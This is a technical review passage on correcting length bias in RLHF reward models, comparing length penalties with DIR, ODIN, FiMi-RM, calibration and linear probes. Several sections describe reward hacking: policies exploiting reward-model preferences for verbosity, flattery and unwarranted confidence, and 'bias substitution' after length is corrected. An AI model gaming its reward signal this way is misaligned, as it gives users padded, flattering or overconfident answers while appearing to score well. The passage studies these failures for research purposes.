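DIR differs from a linear penalty in three ways: it changes the features rather than the finished score, it can remove relations of any shape, and, most importantly, it compares answers to the same prompt. If $\Delta h$ contains no information about which answer is longer, the score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer has the same distribution whether labellers preferred the longer or the shorter one. The reward model must then be equally accurate in both cases, which ODIN's model was not, even with a correlation near zero. But because $b$ is a yes-or-no label, DIR treats an answer that is 5 tokens longer the same as one that is 500 tokens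 longer.

In practice, DIR removed only part of the bias. On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, it lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.533 for the ordinary model to 0.468, so length accounted for about 22% of the variance in scores instead of 28%. This was the lowest correlation among the methods compared, but DIR does not directly reduce the pooled correlation.

RM-Bench's hard pairs are more informative because they set a plain correct answer against a longer, more elaborate wrong one, while its easy pairs do the reverse. At $\lambda = 1$, the main setting, accuracy was about 48% on the hard pairs and 89% on the easy ones, so style still decided many comparisons. At $\lambda = 10$, the gap was much smaller (64% and 75%), and the overall score was slightly higher (70.2 against 69.4).

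### How DIR compares with a penalty

The DIR experiments used PPO to train policies from two starting models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and an earlier Llama 3 model that had only supervised fine-tuning. They included a length penalty as a control, with a coefficient of 0.001 and no reported search over other values. The table gives average accuracy over nine tests with checkable answers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B, SFT only |
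|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.8 | 55.7 |
| PPO with an uncorrected open reward model | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| PPO with a length penalty | 61.4 | 56.5 |
| PPO with ALBM | 63.9 | 57.7 |
| PPO with DIR | 66.2 | 59.3 |

DIR has the highest average on both, but much of its gain on the instruction-tuned model comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Without that test, DIR's lead over the starting model falls from 3.4 points to 0.9. Training with the uncorrected reward model also raised TriviaQA accuracy to 49.0%, so removing length bias explains at most part of the jump.

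The penalty runs look poorly tuned. On the instruction-tuned model, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 76.0% on school mathematics and from 72.3% to 65.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On the SFT model, the same penalty left MMLU accuracy unchanged at 54.45%, which suggests that training had barely moved the policy. The penalty coefficient therefore needs a separate search in each setup.

These tests provide little information about length, and the comparisons that measure it omit the penalty. On Arena-Hard, the DIR policy trained from the instruction-tuned model averaged 679 tokens, against 722 for ALBM and 754 for the starting model. It beat the starting model 54.3% of the time, as judged by a large Qwen model. On MT-Bench, DIR won 56.9% of comparisons with the starting model and ALBM won 50.6%, but with 160 answers per policy, both win rates have a standard error of about four points.

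The difference is clearer on AlpacaEval, where DIR's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Preview was 19.7%, compared with 13.2% for the uncorrected open reward model and 10.6% for ALBM. All of these policies had much higher raw win rates (31.3% for DIR), so their answers probably remained longer than the baseline's.

In one experiment, DIR's developers compared it with a simple control at nearly equal length. They tested DPO with DIR's debiasing term added to the loss against DPO with Park and colleagues' length term. The win rates are against the starting model on Arena-Hard.

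| | Llama 3 8B, SFT only | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.6%, 437 tokens | 44.1%, 701 tokens |
| DPO with a length term | 41.0%, 407 tokens | 46.6%, 691 tokens |
| DPO with DIR | 45.3%, 405 tokens | 49.1%, 685 tokens |

DIR leads by 4.3 and 2.5 points, and its answers are less than 1% shorter. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about two points, which makes the lead suggestive but not conclusive. The length term shortened the instruction-tuned model's answers by only 10 tokens, whereas Park and colleagues had cut length almost in half, so $\alpha$ was probably small. None of the three policies beat the model it started from, so DPO may have been a poor fit for this setup.

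### Two other training methods

Product-of-experts, which Shen, Zheng and colleagues proposed in *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023), is an older way of separating length during training. It trains a main reward model alongside a second one that is meant to soak up the length bias. The method multiplies the two models' predicted probabilities that an answer wins and rescales the result. For Bradley-Terry probabilities, this is the same as adding the score gaps:

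$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)} = \sigma(z_1 + z_2), \qquad p_i = \sigma(z_i)$$

The labels train the sum of two scores, as in ODIN, and reinforcement learning uses only the main one. ODIN uses a loss to tie the second score to the number of tokens, whereas this method disrupts the second model's input so that little except length remains to learn from. The second score need not be linear in length, so this isn't a linear penalty. How much bias the second score absorbs depends on how well the disruption works.

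In the DIR comparison, product-of-experts averaged 63.1 on the nine tests starting from the instruction-tuned model and 57.9 starting from the SFT model. One average was slightly above that of the uncorrected open reward model, and the other was below it. Product-of-experts had lower length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval than that reward model in both cases (11.4% against 13.2%, and 3.3% against 3.9%).

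Response-conditioned modeling, presented at ICLR 2026, treats length as something a user may ask for. It trains the reward model on extra examples with explicit length requirements, so that the model learns to judge content quality separately from whether an answer meets the requirement. Unlike a linear penalty, it can in principle reward length when the prompt calls for it. ALBM's prompt-dependent weight had the same aim.

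### Fitting the curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measure the shape of the length bias first and then train it away. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages. An ordinary reward model trains for about half of the 938 steps and picks up the usual bias. A tiny network $f$, with about 6,400 parameters, then reads only an answer's length and learns to output a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. Finally, the reward model trains on

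$$\mathcal{L}_R + \big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\,f(|y|)\big)\big|$$

so that it has to predict the labels without following the curve. During this stage, the two networks take turns of eight steps each, so that $f$ keeps up with whatever bias remains.

If $f$ were a straight line, the second term would be the correlation with length, and the loss would amount to ODIN's without the length head. FiMi-RM differs from that loss and from a linear penalty by using a curve. Zhao and colleagues found that the reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off, and in places fell slightly. A single penalty per token that was high enough for short answers would therefore be too high for long ones.

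The curve made little difference, though. Zhao and colleagues replaced $f$ with a straight line and used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers. The length-controlled win rate over the SFT model was 71.7% with the line and 72.6% with the curve, and the line's answers were shorter, at 501 characters against 543. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the 0.9-point gap. The paper also gives two win rates for the uncorrected model, 68.25% in its main results and 69.25% in this comparison. The answer length and raw win rate are the same in both places, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint, and the difference between them is about as large as the curve's advantage over the line. A polynomial, which can also curve, did worse than the uncorrected model, at 67.1%.

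The main comparison included a length penalty and ODIN. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate over the SFT model and the mean length in tokens.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, best of 8 | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Gemma 2 9B, best of 8 | Gemma 2 9B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.3%, 148 | 58.6%, 254 | 62.9%, 179 | 57.4%, 267 |
| Length penalty | 69.2%, 144 | 57.7%, 227 | 62.7%, 158 | 57.8%, 250 |
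| ODIN | 71.4%, 115 | 58.9%, 244 | 63.5%, 168 | 58.0%, 214 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6%, 125 | 62.2%, 174 | 66.7%, 123 | 59.5%, 189 |

For the DPO runs, the reward models relabelled 8,000 preference pairs, and the policy trained on the new labels. FiMi-RM has the highest win rate in every column and the shortest answers in all but one. But Zhao and colleagues do not report the length penalty's coefficient, which was evidently too small, because with Qwen the penalty shortened the answers chosen from eight samples by 4 tokens, while ODIN shortened them by 33.

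The accuracy figures for the Qwen reward models also suggest that the penalty was weak. Labellers preferred the longer answer in about 58% of the test pairs. Accuracy on the two kinds of pair implies that the uncorrected model favored the longer answer in about 65% of the test pairs, the penalized model and ODIN in 63%, and FiMi-RM in 57%. A fair comparison would have used a penalty tuned to reach 57% too.

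ODIN is the stronger control here. On Qwen's best-of-eight test, FiMi-RM's win rate was 1.2 points higher than ODIN's, which is within noise, and its answers were 10 tokens longer. FiMi-RM's lead is larger in the other columns, but its answers there are also 12–29% shorter, so the lengths aren't matched. A higher win rate with shorter answers is still a better result, provided the length correction is reliable.

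Later experiments tested FiMi-RM only against the uncorrected model. With GRPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4% and answers became 22% shorter, from 1,285 characters to 999. On a more varied preference dataset, the best-of-eight win rate rose from 62.0% to 66.6%, but answers became only 2% shorter. If length had been the only problem, a gain that large should have come with a larger change in length, so the correlation term may also be improving the reward model in some other way.

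### Correcting scores after training

Some developers have only a finished reward model and can't retrain it. A length penalty with a fitted slope is the simplest correction for them. The calibration that Huang, Qiu and colleagues proposed in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) replaces the single slope with many local ones. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the method fits a straight line to the scores of answers whose lengths lie near that of the answer in question, and treats the line's value as the part of the reward due to length:

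$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat g(|y|)$$

where $\hat g(L)$ is the local estimate at length $L$. Because each length has its own line, the estimates together trace a smooth curve.

The invented reward that levels off, $0.01L - 0.00002L^2$, shows how calibration differs from a fitted penalty. The penalty subtracts 0.006 for every token. Calibration subtracts the curve, whose slope is 0.008 per token at 50 tokens and 0.002 at 200, so it subtracts more per added token in short answers and less in long ones. This brings the reward from length to about zero everywhere, whereas the penalty left a peak at 100 tokens.

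Like the fitted penalty, calibration subtracts any real gain in quality that comes with length, and it goes out of date as the policy's answers change. Recomputing $\hat g$ on the latest answers would help, but an answer's score would then depend on the other answers in the pool.

Fein and colleagues' correction uses a linear probe. A probe is a simple linear model that reads a network's internal features and learns to predict some property from them, here length. Its weights define a direction in the feature space along which the property varies, and a correction can remove that direction. Suppose the reward is $r = W\cdot h$, where $h$ is the last layer's feature vector, and $v$ is the probe's direction scaled to length one. Removing $v$ from the features gives

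$$r' = W\cdot\big(h - (v\cdot h)\,v\big) = r - (W\cdot v)(v\cdot h)$$

This has the form of a penalty with coefficient $W\cdot v$, but it applies to $v\cdot h$, length as represented in the features, instead of the token count. It would be identical to a token-count penalty if $v\cdot h$ were exactly proportional to the number of tokens. In practice, the direction $v$ also captures whatever tends to accompany length in the features, such as detail or formatting. That can be an advantage if the reward model responds more to apparent thoroughness than to token count, but it also makes it harder to know what else the correction removes.

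The coefficient needs no separate tuning because it comes from the reward model's own weights. If the model favors short answers, $W\cdot v$ is negative and the correction adds reward for length. In 2026, researchers retested both the calibration and the probe and examined other biases that such corrections can affect.

### The controls side by side

The trained corrections had very different opponents. Where a method had several experiments, the table gives the one with the most informative control.

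| Correction | Models | Change in length | Change in quality | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced pairs (Singhal and colleagues) | Llama-7B, PPO | Stack: 257 to 148 tokens; RLCD: 94 to 82 | Won 57% and 44% against standard PPO | Uncorrected model; on RLCD, one penalty setting, with 72 tokens and 44% |
| Causal rewards (Wang and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, PPO | Plotted only | Higher Pareto front | Length penalty with seven values, none above 0.001 |
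| DIR | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PPO | 754 tokens (starting model) to 679 | Won 54.3% against the starting model | ALBM and others; the penalty, fixed at 0.001, only on tests with checkable answers |
| Product-of-experts, as tested for DIR | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PPO | – | 63.1 on nine tests, against 62.8 for the starting model | Same as for DIR |
| FiMi-RM (Zhao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, best of 8 | 148 to 125 tokens | Length-controlled win rate from 68.3% to 72.6% | ODIN; a length penalty of unstated strength |

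Only Wang and colleagues tried more than one penalty strength, and their largest value may have been too small. The FiMi-RM experiments include the most useful comparison with another dedicated fix, ODIN, but they use the weakest penalty.

### Reward models that already penalize verbosity

All of these methods assume that the reward model favors long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models overcorrect. Adding a standard length penalty to one of these models without checking can cause a wrong answer to outscore a correct one. In Fein and colleagues' test, the padded correct answers were about 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens, longer than the concise ones. Suppose a reward model scores a padded correct answer 0.3 above a concise wrong one. A penalty of 0.001 per token lowers the correct answer's relative score by 0.4, so the wrong answer wins by 0.1. If the model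 had already scored the wrong answer higher, the penalty would widen the gap.

A fixed penalty always pushes towards shorter answers. A fitted slope, a local calibration and a probe take their direction from the reward model's scores, so they can also push towards longer ones. ODIN's loss, the MMD term and FiMi-RM's correlation term discourage dependence on length in either direction. DIR does too, because a classifier is equally informative whether it recognizes pairs where the shorter answer won or pairs where the longer one did.

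The training data don't reliably show whether a reward model will favor long or short answers. DIR's reward models trained on a public dataset in which preferred answers averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707. The ordinary model's scores still rose with length on RM-Bench, with the correlation of 0.533 given above, although a developer looking only at those averages would have expected a preference for short answers. Scoring concise and padded versions of the same correct answers, as Fein and colleagues did, is a more direct check and takes far less compute than a training run.

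## What a length fix can shift elsewhere

A length fix can shorten answers and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this reward bias substitution. After developers stop the reward from favoring length, training changes some other feature that the reward model wrongly values, such as a confident tone. A per-token penalty, a corrected reward model and a modified preference loss could all have this effect, so a comparison of simple and dedicated fixes has to cover more than length and win rate.

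### Why a length penalty changes other features

The formula for the best policy explains how a penalty on length can affect something else. Let $\phi(y)$ be any measurable feature of an answer, such as whether it contains a hedge. Under a penalty of $\alpha$ per token, the feature's average over the best policy's answers to a prompt changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(y)] = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\phi(y),\,|y|)}{\beta}$$

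If the feature is length itself, its mean falls by $\alpha s^2/\beta$, as shown earlier. A stronger penalty raises the average of any other feature that is more common in the policy's shorter answers, and lowers the average of any that is more common in the longer ones.

Suppose a policy writes half its answers at 100 tokens, hedging in 20% of them, and half at 150 tokens, hedging in 60%. With $\alpha/\beta = 0.02$, the penalty multiplies the weight of a 150-token answer relative to a 100-token one by about 0.37. The share of hedged answers then falls from 40% to 31%, although the penalty depends only on length. Lamparth and colleagues describe the process as optimization pressure moving to another feature. In this example, though, the reward for sounding confident stays the same, and only the mix of answers changes.

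The reward model can add to the effect. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A penalty of 0.08 per token also lowers the reward by about 0.7 for a hedge of about nine tokens, so the penalty and the reward model both discourage hedging.

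Agreement with the user may be linked to length too, but the direction is unclear. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts whose writers the site's users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter, adjusted for the model and the post, so a length penalty could favor flattery. When the models gave only a verdict on the same posts, the verdict had no reliable link with the length of their answers. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite direction. A policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for either verbosity or flattery also did more of the other. In that case, shortening answers might reduce flattery.

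### What a fixed set of answers cannot reveal

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. They might check that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the better answer in each pair. But training uses its scores on answers the policy writes, and length can correlate differently with other features in those answers than in the test set.

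Their first theorem makes this precise with a constructed case that has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and real quality. The reward model adds up all three, the true reward counts only quality, and the correction removes length. The features are unrelated in the test answers. The proof considers four SFT models whose answers correlate length with the other two features in different ways. The table gives the effect of the correction on the best policy, with $\beta = 1$ and each feature scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The third row uses 0.1 where the proof allows any small positive number.

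| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so any score computed from these is also the same, even if the testers know the true quality of every test answer. Adding more test answers or measuring more of their features doesn't reveal the difference between the rows, because that difference is in the SFT model.

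Lamparth and colleagues define bias substitution broadly enough to include the third row, where confidence falls. Their definition covers any change in another unwanted feature when quality doesn't improve. If the correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the proof would still hold.

The theorem shows that such cases can exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the test answers come from a source other than the SFT model. If developers sample test answers from the SFT model and know $\beta$, they can weight each one by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the best policy would do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but add that the estimate is unreliable when the trained policy favors answers that the SFT model rarely writes.

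The second theorem is that measuring the policies before and after the correction is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This is close to true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by the change in true quality and in the other unwanted features. The theorem also requires a measure of true quality and a complete list of the features to watch, and in practice developers have neither. It is still useful as a guide to what to report. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, for instance, scores the policy's own answers but doesn't measure whether the policy became more confident or more flattering.

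### The penalty experiment with GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues used the GRPO experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct discussed earlier to look for substitution in real training. They ran four random seeds for each of the three penalties and scored responses with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five reward models Fein and colleagues had tested.

They measured factual accuracy on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, asking the model for an answer and the probability that it was right. Calibration error is the typical gap between that stated probability and the share of correct answers. The last row is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. Brackets show 95% intervals.

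| Penalty per token | Starting model | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

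With the stronger penalty, the model gave more wrong answers and stated slightly more confidence in them. GRPO without a penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. MMLU accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice questions would have missed the problem. The penalty didn't reliably change how often the model dropped an answer when a user asked whether it was sure.

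Most of the extra calibration error comes from lost accuracy. Accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by four, so the policy is "overconfident" mainly because it is wrong more often. Lamparth and colleagues' label of bias substitution, rather than plain overcorrection, depends on the four-point rise. They did not test whether the policy's reward came to depend more on confidence.

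The figures are also slightly inconsistent. With the stronger penalty, the reported calibration error is 0.41, but the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 0.43. The error cannot be smaller than that gap if calibration error and accuracy were computed from the same answers. Some replies may have had no readable probability and counted only towards accuracy, in which case part of the drop could reflect replies that ignored the requested format.

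The experiment is weak evidence about the effects of a well-tuned penalty. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, possibly because it capped them at 256. The weaker penalty removed that growth, leaving answers four tokens shorter than the starting model's, and its side effects were at or near the threshold of statistical significance. Only the stronger penalty did clear harm, and it made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. A developer who wanted to undo length exploitation would have had no reason to shorten answers that much.

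Lamparth and colleagues did not tune the penalties for quality or estimate how much the reward model favored length. They chose three values and kept $\beta$ and the learning rate fixed. In their other experiment, on a smaller model's answers, this reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. If answers to a prompt varied in length with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a penalty fitted to that correlation would reach 0.04 per token only if their rewards had a standard deviation of about 15. Unless the rewards varied that widely, both penalties were stronger than the bias they were meant to cancel.

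The experiment also didn't include a dedicated fix trained in the same setup, and the paper doesn't report how a judge rated the policies' ordinary answers. The experiment shows that a strong penalty can do harm that length and MMLU scores don't reveal, but not whether ODIN, a probe or another dedicated fix would have done less harm at the same length.

### Calibration and the probe under best-of-N

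Lamparth and colleagues also retested two dedicated corrections without training a policy: Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts a fitted curve, and Fein and colleagues' probe, which removes a length direction from the reward model's features. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and selected the one that each of five reward models scored highest, with and without each correction. The tests used 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 school math problems from GSM8K, separate from those used to fit the corrections.

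As intended, calibration reduced the absolute correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval answers, from 0.316 to 0.037 averaged over the five reward models. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K. The win rates below are length-controlled and compare the answers picked after correction with those picked before it.

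| | DeBERTa | AllenAI Llama 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within AlpacaEval prompts, uncorrected | 0.168 | −0.061 | 0.134 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| With calibration | 0.048 | −0.099 | −0.065 | −0.138 | −0.228 |
| With the probe | 0.005 | −0.011 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, calibration | 50.4% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 51.2% |
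| AlpacaEval win rate, probe | 54.4% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy, uncorrected | 32.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy, calibration | 32.3% | 67.9% | 68.3% | 71.3% | 66.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy, probe | 36.4% | 71.3% | 68.5% | 71.9% | 65.7% |

After calibration, four of the five reward models favored shorter answers within AlpacaEval prompts, and three of those had favored longer ones before. On GSM8K, all five ended up favoring longer answers. A likely reason is that the fitted curve of reward against length also captures differences between prompts. Suppose the reward rises by 0.003 per token across all answers but by only 0.001 among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 0.003 per token leaves a slope of −0.002 within prompts. On GSM8K, harder problems need longer solutions and probably get lower scores, so the fitted curve could fall with length,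 and subtracting it would then reward length.

A simple length penalty would have the same flaw if developers fit its slope to answers pooled across prompts. Developers can avoid it by subtracting each prompt's average reward and length before fitting, or by searching over several penalty values instead. The flaw therefore comes from fitting across prompts, so a more flexible curve doesn't fix it.

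The probe did better, bringing the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts closer to zero for all five models without reversing it and raising the win rate for four of them. On GSM8K, it reduced the average absolute correlation to 0.007. Almost all of the accuracy gains on GSM8K came from the old DeBERTa model, since the others changed by 0.2 points or less.

The AllenAI model was the exception, and the only one that had favored shorter answers on AlpacaEval before either fix. The probe almost removed that preference and calibration strengthened it, but the win rate dropped in both cases, to 46.2% with the probe and 48.7% with calibration. Bringing the length correlation closer to zero therefore did not guarantee better answers.

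The retest's evidence in favor of the probe is limited in several ways. Fein and Lamparth, its first two authors, also led the work that introduced the probe. The retest used calibration at its developers' default strength, although the developers had found that a higher value worked best on a benchmark of reward models. Huang and colleagues also report gains of about 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate from using calibrated rewards for DPO, so best-of-64 may be a harder test of calibration than training is.

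The differences in win rate are also small. Lamparth and colleagues mark even 51.2% as significantly above 50%, although 512 ordinary win-or-lose judgments would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Finer-grained judgments, or prompts where both versions pick the same answer, could reduce that error, but a gain of one or two points is modest either way. The retest also didn't include a length penalty, so it only compares two dedicated fixes with each other and with no fix.

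### What thirty papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference training, including most of the length fixes discussed so far. No paper reported enough to rule out a harmful side effect. Some measure of quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, although the evidence for calibration and the probe came from the retest. Another twelve reported better answers from the trained or selected policy but did not track a stated set of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen, including the SimPO, SamPO and DIR papers, did not measure or isolate the effect on the policy's quality.

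None of the 30 papers measured the policy's confidence. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), one of them, did measure refusals of harmless requests, and found that best-of-N selection with its corrected reward model raised the refusal rate by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

The five papers with evidence of lower quality cover both simple and dedicated methods. For R-DPO, Lamparth and colleagues point to the Reddit summaries at $\beta = 0.05$, where they estimate the length term lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. That gap is about two and a half standard errors and would be significant on its own, although Park and colleagues described their changes as not significant. But it is the worst of several settings, each trained once, and the judge may have favored the longer summaries. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov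 and colleagues, 2025), an independent version of R-DPO on Llama 2 70B also produced shorter answers with flat or lower length-controlled win rates.

Dedicated fixes don't always transfer either. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, trained their own version of ODIN on a small open model. Its length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the policy trained on the uncorrected reward. It was also below the SFT model's 17.0%, so the training run may have failed.

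Counting these results as a score for either side would be a mistake, because a paper enters the group of five if someone happened to find a bad setting, and researchers have retested some methods far more than others. The lack of evidence of harm in some experiments, such as ODIN's original ones, also partly reflects which features the developers chose to measure.

### Reward hacking that remains under a penalty

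*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives independent evidence that controlling length leaves other problems in place. Miao and colleagues trained several models with PPO and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the SFT model's throughout training. With plain PPO, the win rate fell sharply late in training. A length penalty made training more stable, but the win rate still declined later on. They attribute this to habits that length doesn't capture, such as excessive caution, and give example answers.

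Lamparth and colleagues read this as another case in which the penalty moved the problem elsewhere. But Miao and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalized policy was more cautious than the unpenalized one, and plain PPO may have produced just as much caution along with the extra length. Their result shows that some reward hacking persists under a length penalty, but not that the penalty caused any of it.

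Their own fix, EPPO, measures how much the total size of the activations shrinks across the policy's final layer, and subtracts reward when this shrinkage departs from the SFT model's. They compared EPPO with both a length penalty and ODIN, among other methods, so their results also allow an indirect comparison of those two. Each cell gives the share of comparisons that EPPO won and lost against that method on Llama 3 8B, so a smaller winning margin for EPPO means the other method did better.

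| EPPO's opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 76%, 7% | 78%, 10% | 68%, 12% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 69%, 9% | 52%, 18% | 58%, 16% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 59%, 11% | 46%, 21% | 51%, 20% |
| ODIN | 61%, 11% | 44%, 22% | 56%, 16% |

ODIN did slightly better than the length penalty on all three sets, though by only two points on AlpacaFarm. But the KL penalty, another simple control, did about as well as ODIN on the first two sets and better on AlpacaFarm. Wins against a shared opponent are an imprecise way to compare two methods, and GPT-4 may have preferred longer answers.

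An audit of the reward model from the GRPO experiment gives another reason to expect problems beyond length. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with the preferences of a strong language model. The reward model favored 10 of 17 candidate features that the language model disliked, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A perfect length correction would not remove these biases. The audit did not test whether a policy learns to exploit them.

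### Side effects of simple and dedicated fixes

The earlier formula also applies to dedicated fixes. If a fix subtracts an amount $d(x,y)$ from the reward, a small increase in its strength changes the average of another feature $\phi$ in proportion to $-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, d)/\beta$. For a length penalty, $d$ is the number of tokens. For ODIN, it is roughly the output of the length head, and for the probe it is the part of the reward that follows the length direction in the features. A dedicated fix has fewer side effects than a length penalty only if its $d$ covaries less with hedging, detail and other useful features than token count does, and it could just as well covary more. Fein and colleagues built their length probe from long and short versions of the same answers, so if the long versions hedge more, removing the length direction also changes how the reward model treats hedges.

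With the probe method, unlike a length penalty, developers can build a second probe for hedging and remove the length and hedging directions together. After Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction, reward models came to prefer direct answers where they had ranked the answers correctly and hedged answers where they had ranked them wrongly. This would directly address the side effect in the GRPO experiment, but the method only works for features that someone has thought to look for. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that in image classification, correcting for one known shortcut can increase a model's reliance on another.

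Neither dedicated fixes nor simple ones have been shown to have fewer side effects. DIR kept more accuracy than a length penalty did, but the penalty was tested at only one untuned value. The clearest harm from a simple penalty occurred when it was strong enough to make responses shorter than the starting model's. Calibration, a dedicated fix, often worsened the dependence on length within prompts.

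A direct test would train one model with a dedicated fix and another with a tuned penalty, both to the same answer length, and compare their accuracy, confidence and flattery as well as win rate. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and repeating the test with SFT models from different families. They also suggest applying a correction at partial strength. If a weaker version improves the answers and the full version makes them worse, the full correction is too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something useful.

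Much of this test is feasible. Lamparth and colleagues ran their GRPO experiments on single GPUs and had already fitted a length probe to the same Skywork reward model. With four more training runs, using the probe instead of the penalty at a strength that gave answers of about 188 tokens, they could have compared a simple fix with a dedicated one on the side effects they were studying.
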